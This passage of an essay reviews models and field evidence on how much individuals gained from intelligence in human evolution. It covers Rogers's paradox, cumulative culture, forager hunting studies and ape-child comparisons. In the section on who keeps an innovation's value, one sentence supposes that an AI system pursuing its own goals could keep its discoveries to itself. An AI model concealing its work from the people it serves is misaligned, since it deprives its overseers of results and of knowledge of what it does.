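| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Copiers stop spreading at 56% of the population, where they do as well as learners. By then they are right only 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Average fitness is 1.1, the same as before anyone copied. It was slightly higher when a quarter of the population copied, but copiers were still better off than learners, so copying kept spreading. Biologists call this result Rogers's paradox because people usually credit culture with our species' success.

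A learner's fitness stays at 1.1 whether nobody copies her or half the population does. If one copier in each generation became a learner at the equilibrium, she would gain nothing, because the two types do equally well there. But fresher information would raise the combined fitness of the others by about 0.11, slightly more than the 0.10 that a learner gains over a snerdwump who guesses.

In the model, a snerdwump still benefits from intelligence because it saves her effort, but she gains nothing when others use her discoveries. A cleverer learner who spends 0.85 on her search instead of 0.9 gains the difference in fitness. If all learners improved this much, average fitness at the equilibrium would rise to 1.15.

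Relatives share many of the inventor's genes, but Boyd and colleagues report that realistic degrees of relatedness between copiers and the people they copy do not change the basic result. In the fish-trap example, the inventor's sister gains 0.18 of a child, but so does every unrelated woman. Helping her sister spreads the inventor's genes only if the sister learns sooner or better than the others.

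### Copying that leaves room for improvement

Rogers did not conclude that human culture was useless. He listed several possibilities his model left out: people might selectively copy successful individuals or useful behaviours, improve what they copy, and choose between copying and investigating according to how good their information is.

In 2007 Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed a "critical learner", who copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, compares this strategy with Rogers's two types, learners and ordinary copiers, in a gentler environment that stays the same in 90% of generations. The right behaviour adds 1 to a baseline fitness of 1. A search reduces fitness by 0.2 and succeeds half the time, so learners have a fitness of 1.3. When the population contains only Rogers's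 two types, 83% end up copying and average fitness is still 1.3. Critical learners displace both types. A population of only critical learners would be right about 91% of the time and have an average fitness of about 1.87.

Critical learners do better because they search only when they need to. This requires them to tell when a copied behaviour is wrong, which takes no effort in the model, but a real forager might eat a slightly poisonous root for years without connecting it with her headaches.

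People can also improve what they copy, even with little understanding of it. Boyd and colleagues give the example of bows, which vary in length, thickness, taper and curvature. If a bow is good but not optimal, about half of all very small random changes will improve it, while most large changes will make it worse. Someone who starts from a good bow has a much easier task than someone who starts from a stick. An archer might notice that her uncle's bow shoots farther than hers, is thicker and less tapered, and has a different plait of sinew. If she copies all three features, her bow will improve, even though only the plait makes a difference.

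Even a community determined to reward the inventor of the kayak rudder would have had trouble deciding who that was. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter in West Greenland, wanted to stop kayaks from veering off course while hunters aimed their guns. He tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't work, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his prestige, but their rudders were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates worked there, and hunters improved them over the next fifty years.

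Selective copying and gradual improvement explain how culture can raise average fitness, which Rogers's model could not explain, but they don't give an inventor a larger share of the benefit. Where people can improve their tools by copying whoever is most successful, inventiveness may even matter less to an individual. The ability to choose a good teacher and learn quickly matters more, and it does benefit the person who has it, since someone who learns to make a fish trap gets to eat the fish it catches.

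### How accurately skills pass from person to person

Improvements can only accumulate if skills last long enough for someone to improve them. Suppose everyone who has a skill teaches it to one successor, who learns it with probability p. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who ever have the skill is:

- 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts for 10 people on average, and at 95% it lasts for 20. In a species that copies badly, going from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 people to 2.2. A small gain in the ability to teach or imitate could therefore have had a large effect once that ability was good.

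The formula assumes a single line of apprentices, which makes skills look more fragile than they are in a group. If every holder of a skill has two pupils, the skill is certain to die out eventually when p is 50% or less. At 90% accuracy, the chance that it ever dies out is only 1.2%, provided there are always enough pupils. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore makes little difference to a simple skill, but it could matter a great deal for a skill with twenty steps, all of which a pupil has to get right.

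In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used a simulation to test how important accurate copying is to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The simulated population starts with two of ten possible basic traits. At each step, it invents another basic trait, combines two traits, modifies a trait, or loses one, with less useful traits more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many different probabilities for these four events, using the loss rate to represent inaccurate copying.

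The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the resulting culture was. Combination explained 30% when considered alone, modification explained about 10%, and the rate of new invention had no significant effect. Cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and it grew sharply when their share fell from 50% to 40%.

Some of this follows from the design of the simulation. The four probabilities add up to one, so a loss rate above 50% means that traits disappear more often than new ones arrive. When Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently, loss was still the most important factor, but modification mattered more than combination. They acknowledge that nobody in their model can create a complex, highly useful trait from scratch, so the model excludes heroic inventors by design.

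Their result weakens the idea that a group's technology depends mainly on how many brilliant inventors it has. It doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to culture, because combining and modifying traits can take a good deal of thought, and accurate copying may depend on language and teaching. Muthukrishna and Henrich's *Innovation in the Collective Brain* likewise attributes innovation more to luck, recombination and small improvements across a social network than to a few talented people.

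### Brains and knowledge growing together

In the model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, brains can keep growing even if inventors gain little from their inventions, because the knowledge that makes a large brain worthwhile can come from other people's discoveries.

The simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. Each individual has a brain of size b and knowledge a, which can't exceed b. The probability of dying before reproducing is:

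- (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. If λ is 1, an individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% chance of dying, and filling that brain with knowledge reduces the chance to about 9%. Suppose a child has a brain of size 60 in a group where nobody knows more than 50 units. If she learns only from others, her risk of dying is about 16%, because she has nothing to fill the extra space. Larger brains become worthwhile as the group's knowledge grows.

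The equations also separate the benefit to the group from the benefit to the individual. Each additional unit of average knowledge lets the environment support roughly ten more individuals, but an individual's chance of having offspring depends on how much she knows compared with the group's average. At the strongest setting in the simulation, someone one unit above average is 46% more likely to give birth than someone at the average. If everyone else learns that unit too, her advantage disappears and the group has room for about ten more members, much as happened with the fish trap.

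Brain size and knowledge can each increase the other. A group with more knowledge can support more people, so it has more teachers and more chances for accidental improvements. This favours larger brains and longer childhoods. This process works only if copying is accurate and the young can learn from knowledgeable adults other than their parents. Learners avoid Rogers's paradox because they choose whom to copy and they pass on lucky improvements.

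Larger rewards for knowledge do not always make runaway brain growth more likely. When nearly all births go to the most knowledgeable individuals, brains grow rapidly at first, but group members soon become too similar to learn much from one another, and groups are more likely to die out. Runaway growth is more likely where reproduction is more equal, for example because most people form pairs or share food.

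The simulation shows how the fitness return to intelligence could stay high enough to enlarge brains even if inventors received almost nothing for their inventions. It can't show how much of the growth in hominid brains happened for this reason, because it represents all knowledge as a single number and assumes that a larger brain can hold more knowledge.

### Payment for thinking

In the fish-trap example, the neighbours give the inventor nothing in return. In *Headmen, shamans, and mothers*, Hagen, Garfield and Lightner (2025) argue that people often did reward others for their thinking, and that these rewards helped large brains evolve.

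Hagen and colleagues compare a brain to an expensive computer whose owner rents out its spare capacity. Demanding thought may increase the brain's energy use by less than 5%, and even during sleep its consumption falls only to about 85% of the waking level. A forager has to feed her brain anyway, so she can think about someone else's problem using little extra energy. Hagen and colleagues call such help a computational service, meaning thinking that the recipient's own brain could in principle have done. The recipient could give food, help, deference or mating opportunities in return. A mother who works out what is wrong with her sick child benefits through the child's survival.

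Many of these services are hard to copy, which is a good reply to Rogers. A leader who settles a quarrel over a marriage draws on what she knows about the tempers, histories and interests of the people involved. Her advice is useless in the next quarrel, and someone who had watched her settle a few would still find it hard to work out how she did it. People can't benefit by copying her, as they can by copying a learner in Rogers's model, so anyone who wants her judgment has to keep coming back.

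A fish trap is easier to copy, but grateful neighbours might still give its inventor food or prestige. If every neighbour gave back 1% of what she gained, the inventor would have about 2.33 children instead of 2.15, and her neighbours would still have about 2.18. If they each gave back only a sixth of 1%, she would have as many children as they did. The argument that selection did not favour inventors therefore holds only if their neighbours gave back almost nothing, or if cleverness had much larger drawbacks than in this example. Even if her neighbours gave back 1%, the inventor would receive only about 2% of the value of her idea.

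Hagen and colleagues show how thinkers could have been rewarded, but how large the reward was is an empirical question. Anthropologists have investigated it by measuring whether knowledgeable foragers have more children. Mating opportunities could have rewarded thinkers, but they could also have produced the unequal reproduction that hindered the growth of knowledge in the Cultural Brain Hypothesis simulation.

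### Who keeps the value of an innovation

Modern inventors can use patents, trade secrets and courts to get paid, but most of the value of their work still goes to other people. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2% of the total value of innovation as profits beyond a normal return on their investment. Consumers received most of the rest. (The similarity to the forager's 2% is a coincidence.) Nordhaus put the innovators' initial share at around 7% and judged that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year.

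His estimate covers companies' profits but not the wages of the engineers who had the ideas. Innovation could still have been a good investment, since 2.2% of an enormous benefit can be a great deal of money. As with the fish trap, a tiny share can be enough to keep people inventing.

The return that matters for AI depends on what someone wants to predict. The social return matters for predicting how much faster medicine would advance with more intelligent AI systems, and it makes little difference there who profits from a new drug. The private return matters more for predicting how much a developer will spend on a better system, or how much power the system's owner will gain. Weak selection for inventiveness among foragers would be poor evidence about either return, because the social return never affected selection within a group, and the private return depended on how easily neighbours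 could copy an invention.

An AI developer might keep a much larger share of an invention's benefit than a forager could. Suppose the developer runs ten thousand copies of a system, and one copy finds a faster algorithm. The other copies can start using it at once, and the whole benefit goes to the developer. The forager lost her lead when her neighbours copied her, but copying among the developer's own systems multiplies its gain. The developer could also keep the algorithm on its own computers, whereas a forager would struggle to hide a fishing method for years. An AI system that pursued its own goals and controlled what happened to its output could keep its discoveries to itself in the same way.

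Secrecy has drawbacks, though. To make money from a pump or a drug, a company usually has to sell it, and competitors can then analyze it. Outsiders also can't improve a design they have never seen. Reimer's rudder worked only after other hunters had copied it badly, and a developer that kept everything to itself would have to rely on its own staff and systems to make such useful mistakes. If those systems were identical copies, they might make the same mistakes and overlook the same improvements, so ten thousand of them might find far fewer improvements than ten thousand different people would.

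## Field studies of foragers

Anthropologists can test parts of the ancestral chain by living among foragers and recording what they know, what they catch and how many children they raise. Most studies cover a single link: whether knowledge brings in food, whether food brings status, or whether status brings children. Very few directly compare people's scores on a mental test with how many children they have.

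### Knowledge and food

Reyes-García, Guèze and colleagues (2016), in *The Adaptive Nature of Culture*, studied three societies that combine foraging with farming: the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, the Baka of the Congo Basin and the Punan of Borneo. Researchers lived in six villages for 18 months and tested 393 adults. Each person tried to name ten game animals from pictures, skulls, feathers or recorded calls. They also reported how often they hunted and whether they had caught difficult prey such as tapir. Six neighbours rated each person as a hunter.

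The researchers combined the three results into one score for hunting knowledge, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. One unit is therefore roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of the others.

Once a week, on a random day, the researchers visited each household and asked what people had killed in the previous two days and how long they had spent hunting. Each additional unit of hunting knowledge was associated with 2.38 times the odds of catching anything, which is the difference between a 50% chance and about a 70% chance. Among people who caught something, each additional unit was associated with 0.84 kg more game per hour, a big difference given that the whole sample averaged 0.98 kg per hour. Adjusting for differences between villages reduced the estimate to 0.65 kg and made it less certain.

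Part of this result comes from how the score was built. Jeremy Koster, an anthropologist who commented on the study, pointed out that people's reports of their own kills and their neighbours' ratings measure hunting success, so they would correlate with larger catches even if knowledge made no difference. Only the naming task tests knowledge directly, and a hunter may recognise a skull because he has butchered many animals. Koster would rather know whether a hunter who hears a bird can tell what kind of tree it is in, or whether he can approach an animal without alarming it. Anthropologists have found such knowledge hard to measure.

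Adults reported being sick on about 5% of the days covered, and those who knew more medicinal plants did not report significantly fewer sick days. There was weak evidence that broader knowledge helped. Among people who reported any sickness, each additional unit on a combined score for hunting and plant knowledge was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the share of days spent sick. But sick days are a poor measure of whether a remedy works. As another commentator, Edmond Dounias, observed, a remedy can work every time and the patient can still fall ill again the next morning.

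Reyes-García and colleagues also measured body mass index, upper-arm thickness and skinfolds, expecting knowledgeable people to be better nourished. They found no consistent relationship, except that men with one unit more hunting knowledge had slightly thicker arms and a body mass index almost one point higher, which is about two and a half kilograms for a man 1.63 metres tall. The researchers suggest that respected hunters may enjoy better health, while Koster suggests that well-fed men may make better hunters.

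According to the researchers, sharing explains the weak link to nutrition. The Punan consider it compulsory to share game, and people in all three societies routinely share meat and knowledge of common remedies. As with the fish trap, a skilled hunter's knowledge may therefore benefit his neighbours about as much as it benefits him.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on what they saw in the villages and did not trace who ate each animal. They acknowledge that diet and exercise could also have hidden a link. A hunter may still gain from sharing meat. Koster expects much of it to go to relatives, to people who will return the favour, and perhaps to possible mates and allies.

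Nutrition is also a doubtful measure of fitness. Dounias reports that older Punan women know the most about their environment but are the worst nourished, because custom obliges them to leave food for younger people when it is scarce. A grandmother who goes hungry so that her grandchildren can eat may be increasing her fitness.

### How long hunting takes to learn

Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, tested whether hunters perform best when they are strongest, as they would if hunting depended mainly on strength. They studied 59 Tsimane' men, none of whom had been to school. Over ten months, an interviewer asked the men about their hunts every other day and recorded 420 trips and 654 kills.

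| Measure | Age at peak |
|---|---|
| Noticing tracks, sounds, smells and droppings | mid-20s |
| Body strength | 29 |
| Meeting animals | 37 |
| Killing animals | 39 |
| Calories brought in per hour | about 45 |

A man of 43 was about as strong as a man of 20 but a much better hunter. Marksmanship doesn't seem to account for this, since scores in an archery contest depended mainly on body weight. Men took longest to learn how to find important prey and get close enough to kill it. They developed these skills over ten to twenty years after reaching adult size, while they were already hunting.

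Gurven and colleagues compared men of different ages rather than following the same men through life, so older men may simply have hunted more when they were young. The researchers also used age as a proxy for skill. Their results suggest that experience is valuable, but not that a more intelligent man would have learned faster or ended up with more meat.

Tsimane' men killed 88% of the howler monkeys they pursued, but only 37% of the brocket deer, even though they carried shotguns on more than half of their hunts. They had plenty of room to improve at hunting deer, unlike the imagined hunters in Yudkowsky's case for diminishing fitness returns, who could already outwit their prey reliably. However, greater intelligence might not have been what the Tsimane' hunters lacked.

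Whether returns diminish may also depend on the food. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, combined published records of 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. Their model links the amount of food to a forager's skill through an exponent, η:

- food is proportional to skill^η

A 10% gain in skill brings 21% more food when η is 2, but only 5% more when η is one half. Pretelli and colleagues found that η was probably higher for tubers (89% probability) and game (86%) than for fruit. The best fruit picker gathers little more than an average one, perhaps because she can carry only so much. Returns to skill accelerate for game and tubers, so a child with moderate skill still gets very little.

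This is some evidence against the idea that returns to hunting skill soon level off. But it covers people only up to age 20, most of whom were still improving, and returns that accelerate for teenagers could level off for master hunters. The model also estimates skill from age and sex and treats strength and knowledge as one quantity, so when a boy brings home more meat at 18 than at 12, it can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of growth.

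### Luck and reputation

Successful hunting can bring status only if other people can tell who hunts well. This is hard to tell among the Hadza, a people of about 1,000 in northern Tanzania, who mostly hunt alone. In one study, a Hadza hunter killed an animal of any size on only about 16% of days. He might kill a large one only once every one to three months, so a good hunter can easily have a worse month than a poor one.

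*A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018) cites Hill and Kintigh's calculations that estimating a man's average catch to within 20% would take 260 days of observation among the Ache of Paraguay and more than 600 hunting days among the !Kung of southern Africa. The weekly visits in the study of the Tsimane', Baka and Punan covered about 38 days per person.

Luck of this kind makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If half of the variation in recorded catches is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between knowledge and catch will appear as about 0.21. Many researchers therefore ask people who the good hunters are, assuming that neighbours have had years to find out.

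Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested that assumption. They photographed Hadza hunters, asked people to rank those they had recently lived with, and got 67 usable rankings of 71 men. When they split the rankings at random into two halves, the results agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.89. They also tested the hunters' archery, eyesight, strength in drawing a bow and ability to recognise 21 recorded animal calls.

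Age, archery, strength and knowledge of calls together explained 44% of the variation in reputation. Strength was the best single predictor, explaining 19% by itself, followed by knowledge of calls at 16%. Eyesight explained almost nothing. Reputation therefore reflects real skills, including one that depends on memory. The remaining variation could come from skills that nobody tested, such as tracking and stealth, or from gossip and popularity. Reputation was less informative about middling hunters. When the researchers left out the 27 men with the best and worst reputations, only strength remained a statistically significant predictor.

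Intelligence could also help a man attract a wife more directly. Hadza women often name it as one of the most important traits in a husband, although it ranks fourth, after hunting ability, character and looks.

Other societies make it difficult for a good hunter to gain status. *Foraging Performance, Prosociality, and Kin Presence Do Not Predict Lifetime Reproductive Success* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2018) describes the Batek of Peninsular Malaysia, who strongly discourage boasting. A successful hunter would usually enter camp quietly and hand the carcass to someone else to butcher and distribute. Men who had hunted together were reluctant to tell anthropologists which of them had shot the animal.

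### Status, hunting and children

*Men's Status and Reproductive Success in 33 Nonindustrial Societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) provides the broadest evidence on whether men of higher status have more children. It combined 46 studies that compared men's status, including their hunting ability, with measures of reproductive success such as the number of surviving children. Men of higher status tended to have greater reproductive success. Among foragers, the average effect was roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32), which means that differences in status account for only about 3% of the variation in reproductive success. For studies of hunting alone, the average effect was 0.20.

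von Rueden and Jaeggi wanted to know whether status mattered less to foragers, who are often more equal than farmers or herders. They found no significant difference. Kraft and colleagues reply that many foragers are not especially equal. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, for example, have specialised occupations and store food. The comparison shows that status can matter under many ways of getting food, but it may not show what happens in a society that works as hard as the Batek do to prevent status differences.

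Kraft and colleagues also list 13 samples in which researchers compared hunting with reproductive success. The relationship was statistically significant in eight of them, but three of those eight were of the Hadza, so the eight results are not fully independent. The samples ranged from 12 to 364 men. In the !Kung sample of 26 men, good hunters had 1.8 more surviving children than poor hunters. The difference was not statistically significant, although one that large would matter a great deal to natural selection.

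In a 2014 study of 54 Hadza men, Apicella found that stronger men had better reputations as hunters, and that reputation predicted reproductive success even after she controlled for strength. This makes it less likely that strength alone explains why good hunters have more children. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues caution that another factor could still explain the link. For example, a man who has been healthy all his life might hunt well, learn quickly and father many children, even if none of these caused the others.

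A man's reputation as a hunter has sometimes predicted his reproductive success where measured catches have not. Among the Tsimane', men with good reputations had more children in villages with more outside contact, but in remote villages, men who caught more meat per hour did not have more children. Reputation may be the better measure because it averages out luck over years of hunting. It may also reflect other qualities that help a man find a wife.

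Data on the Batek allow a rare test of whether better foragers have more children over their whole lifetimes. The anthropologists Kirk and Karen Endicott recorded what people caught or gathered on 93 days in 1975 and 1976, and researchers followed the families until 2016, by which time everyone in the original study had reached the end of their usual reproductive years. The 25 men averaged 7.1 children and the 19 women 7.7, and individual totals ranged from 0 to 17. Better foragers of either sex did not have more children, and in many of the estimates they had fewer.

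The women's results are valuable because almost all the other evidence is about men. Kraft and colleagues believe theirs was the first direct test of whether women who forage more efficiently have more children. A sample of 19 is too small to settle that question, and women's thinking might be related to their children's survival in ways that don't involve foraging. For example, weighing the tubers a mother brought home would not measure her judgement about an illness.

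Kraft and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect as small as the forager average would take about 200 people, so they could have expected to detect only a much stronger effect. Child mortality was also lower among the Batek than among many foragers, with 18% dying before age 15 compared with 40 to 50% elsewhere. Lower mortality leaves fewer deaths that extra food could prevent.

### Mental tests and children

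Vashro and Cashdan (2014), in *Spatial cognition, mobility, and reproductive success in northwestern Namibia*, came closer to measuring intelligence itself. They tested mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object from another angle, which may help people find their way. The participants were Twe and Tjimba, part-time foragers who travel long distances on foot. Each participant looked at 24 pictures of hands turned in different directions and had 7.5 seconds for each to decide whether it was a left or a right hand.

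Men who scored higher had visited more places outside their home area in the past year. According to the statistical model, a man with 75% correct answers would have visited about four such places, and a man with a perfect score nearly eight. In a separate comparison of 31 men, men had had children with an average of 0.15 more women for each additional place they had visited. Together, these figures suggest that a man with a perfect score would have had children with an average of about 0.5 more women than a man with 75% correct.

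But when Vashro and Cashdan compared test scores with reproductive success directly, they found no relationship, although their abstract states that men who did better on the test had children with more women. The evidence linking test scores to travel, and travel to reproduction, was also weak. The estimated link between scores and places visited rests on nine men, because few of those who took the test also described their travels two years later. The researchers had also excluded the lower-scoring half of participants, many of whom seemed not to have understood the task. Men who travelled more in the past year did not have significantly more children, and a measure of lifetime travel did not predict the number of children or partners.

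Even if every link in such a chain is real, the overall correlation can be weak. Suppose mental ability correlates at 0.3 with hunting skill, and hunting skill correlates at 0.2 with number of children. If ability affects the number of children only through hunting, the correlation between ability and number of children is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Ability may also help in other ways, which would strengthen the correlation, or have drawbacks that weaken it.

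Foragers have taken broader mental tests, but comparisons of their scores with their numbers of children are very hard to find. Trumble, Stieglitz and colleagues (2015), in *Testosterone and Male Cognitive Performance in Tsimane Forager-Horticulturalists*, asked 94 men to remember lists of words, repeat strings of digits, name as many animals as they could and pick out symbols on a page. They found that men with more testosterone did better at remembering words and finding symbols. They suggested that a good memory might help a man hunt and have more children, but did not test this. Other anthropologists have recorded how many children Tsimane' men have, so a direct comparison looks feasible, though it would probably need far more than 94 men.

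### How small an effect selection can use

A short calculation shows how little a field study can tell us about the weakest effects. Batek men averaged six children who survived past the age of five. Suppose the standard deviation was three, and that ability has a correlation r with the number of surviving children, in women as well as men. People one standard deviation above average in ability then have 3r more children, which is r/2 as a share of the average. If half of the variation in ability is genetic, and the same genes account for the advantage in children, the standard formula for the response to selection gives:

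- rise in average ability per generation = ½ × r/2 = r/4 standard deviations

With a correlation of r and generations of 25 years, average ability rises by one standard deviation every 100/r years. If r is small, a researcher needs about (2.8/r)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Correlation, r | Extra children per standard deviation of ability | Years to raise ability by one standard deviation | People needed to detect it |
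|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 500 | about 200 |
| 0.06 | 0.18 | 1,700 | about 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 10,000 | about 78,000 |
| 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 400,000 | about 125 million |

The weakest correlation in the table would still raise ability by ten standard deviations in four million years. It amounts to one extra surviving child for about every 1,300 people who are one standard deviation more able than average, which is too small an effect for any anthropologist to detect. Detecting even the correlation of 0.06 would require more than twice as many people as there are Hadza. A modest fitness return to intelligence could therefore have transformed the human mind, and the null results from the Batek and from Namibia are not evidence against this.

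The calculation is an equal problem for the view that the positive studies show a large fitness return. If hunters have more children because of inherited ability, and the correlation is really 0.2, average ability should rise by a standard deviation in about 500 years. Ability can't have risen that fast for long, so either most differences between hunters probably come from practice, health and luck, or the genes that help with hunting have other drawbacks.

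Living foragers are also an uncertain guide to the people among whom human intelligence evolved. The Tsimane' hunt with shotguns, the Batek got about 40% of their calories from farmed food, mostly by trade, and the Twe and Tjimba have received monthly food from the government. A gun may make it less important to approach prey cleverly, and bought rice may keep a bad hunter's children alive. Ancestral foragers could have gained more from intelligence than these people do, or less if they shared food more thoroughly.

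At a selection equilibrium, the drawbacks of a slightly larger brain cancel its benefits. Even a perfect study of ancestral foragers might therefore have found no correlation between inherited ability and number of children, although ability was very useful. To isolate the benefits, researchers would have to compare people whose abilities differ for reasons that don't bring those drawbacks, such as having had a better teacher.

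## Apes, archaeology and stranded explorers

Field studies compare people who differ in ability but live in much the same surroundings, while the comparative and historical record lets researchers compare people who have much the same brains but live in very different surroundings.

### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace's *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) compared the skulls of apes, Europeans and the peoples he called savages. On a scale that gave apes a brain size of 10, he put these peoples at 26 and Europeans at 32. Some of the largest skulls he knew of came from Chile and the Arctic.

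Wallace noted that the best mathematics students in England often earned more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He thought that even a thousand to one would understate the gap between a good mathematician and someone from a tribe that counted only to three or five. Yet their brains might be the same size, or differ only by a ratio of 5 to 6. He reasoned that natural selection makes an organ only as good as its owner needs, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough for a forager. He called the human brain an organ that "seems prepared in advance", and concluded that some higher intelligence had guided its evolution.

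Wallace shared the racial prejudices of his time, and he underestimated how much foragers have to think. He believed they hunted with no more ingenuity than jaguars and wolves, but Tsimane' men need ten to twenty years of adult practice to hunt well. Even so, foragers' descendants can learn higher mathematics, and it is still puzzling that selection for finding food and allies produced a brain that can do so.

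### Reasoning and inherited knowledge

Pinker answers Wallace in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Animals and plants evolve defences against being eaten, such as speed, armour and poison, and the species that eat them slowly evolve ways around those defences. Humans can find ways around them within a lifetime by reasoning about causes and working together. For example, a hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, but her prey may need thousands of years to evolve a defence against it. Pinker calls this human way of living the cognitive niche, a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

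His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They fanned smoke into it, saw where the smoke came out, and sealed those exits with dirt. They dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the others could hear where it stopped. They dug there and found the armadillo.

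The second step explains mathematics. People use the same words for a messenger who goes from Paris to Istanbul and a meeting that goes from three o'clock to four. Pinker thinks this reflects an ability to reuse ideas about places and forces for abstract subjects, treating the value of a variable like an object's position and a cause like a push. As evidence that such metaphors are more than fixed phrases, he cites mistakes that children can't have learned from adults, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?"

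Boyd and colleagues doubt that reasoning can explain how foragers survive. They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average −25 to −35 °C. The Netsilik, who live there, made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks.

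To get the fat, a hunter had to find a hole in the sea ice where seals came up to breathe. He opened it and smelled it to check that a seal still used it, then felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole with snow, tied a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Boyd and colleagues think nobody could work all this out alone. People manage it because earlier generations accumulated the knowledge, often without understanding why a technique worked. Women in Fiji, for example, avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give different reasons for it.

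The two accounts differ over how much an unusually able person would gain from her ability. If people survive mainly by reasoning about causes, she should do well even in a strange place with nobody to teach her. If they survive mainly on inherited knowledge, her ability would help her little there and would mostly be useful for learning quickly and choosing good teachers. It could even harm her. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a cyanide-containing root that people make edible by long leaching and toasting. Small amounts of cyanide have no taste but do serious damage over time, so someone clever enough to test a shorter recipe might wrongly conclude that it worked.

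Neither side claims that its own explanation is enough. Pinker says that language lets people build on one another's discoveries, and Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible thinking matters. The man with the vine may have invented his trick on the spot or seen an uncle do it, and the two sides disagree mainly about which is more typical.

Copying may also require some individual ability first. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which copying reliably takes hold only among individuals of intermediate ability relative to their problems. Less able individuals give one another cues too unreliable to be worth following, and more able ones have little need to copy.

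The two accounts are closer on mathematics than they look. Pinker stresses that people find abstract reasoning difficult and that in most times and places they have had number words only for "one", "two" and "many". A child who learns calculus uses analogies that other people took centuries to find. Her brain makes this possible, but she depends on knowledge passed down by others as much as a Netsilik hunter does.

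### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans start life with a general advantage over apes or a special talent for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups. The other six were social, such as using a person's gaze or pointing to find a reward.

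| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its rattle | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

A general advantage should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. They did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, although a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which then help children acquire their other skills. They also mention that humans may instead specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children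 did better on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause. This second explanation would fit Pinker's account quite well.

The children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tests depends heavily on copying, one of three scales that Herrmann and colleagues averaged. Without copying, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. The researchers tested copying with only three trials per participant.

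Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children in this and similar studies differed in more than species. Only the apes were in cages. The children had also grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them over, while most of the apes had little such experience. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised in human cultural surroundings did about as well as the children. The ages differed too, since the apes in the 2007 study were between 3 and 21. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, noting that their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and were bolder than the children around new people and objects.

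The tests may also be poor at detecting differences between other species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 18 monkeys and found that they did about as well as apes. Chimpanzees beat macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. In *The lemur baseline*, lemurs matched apes on the social tasks, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Either a larger brain adds very little to these skills, or the tasks, which researchers designed with human skills in mind, fail to measure much of what it adds.

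A two-year-old's brain also has years of growth ahead of it, so equal scores at that age can't show how much of the later gap between humans and apes comes from the brain and how much from what children learn. But the scores do weaken the argument from chimpanzees, which attributes the whole gap to a slightly better brain. If children's main early advantage is in learning from others, much of the gap comes from having useful knowledge to learn from them. Christiano has a separate objection to the argument, that evolution was not selecting for technology.

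### From large brains to industry

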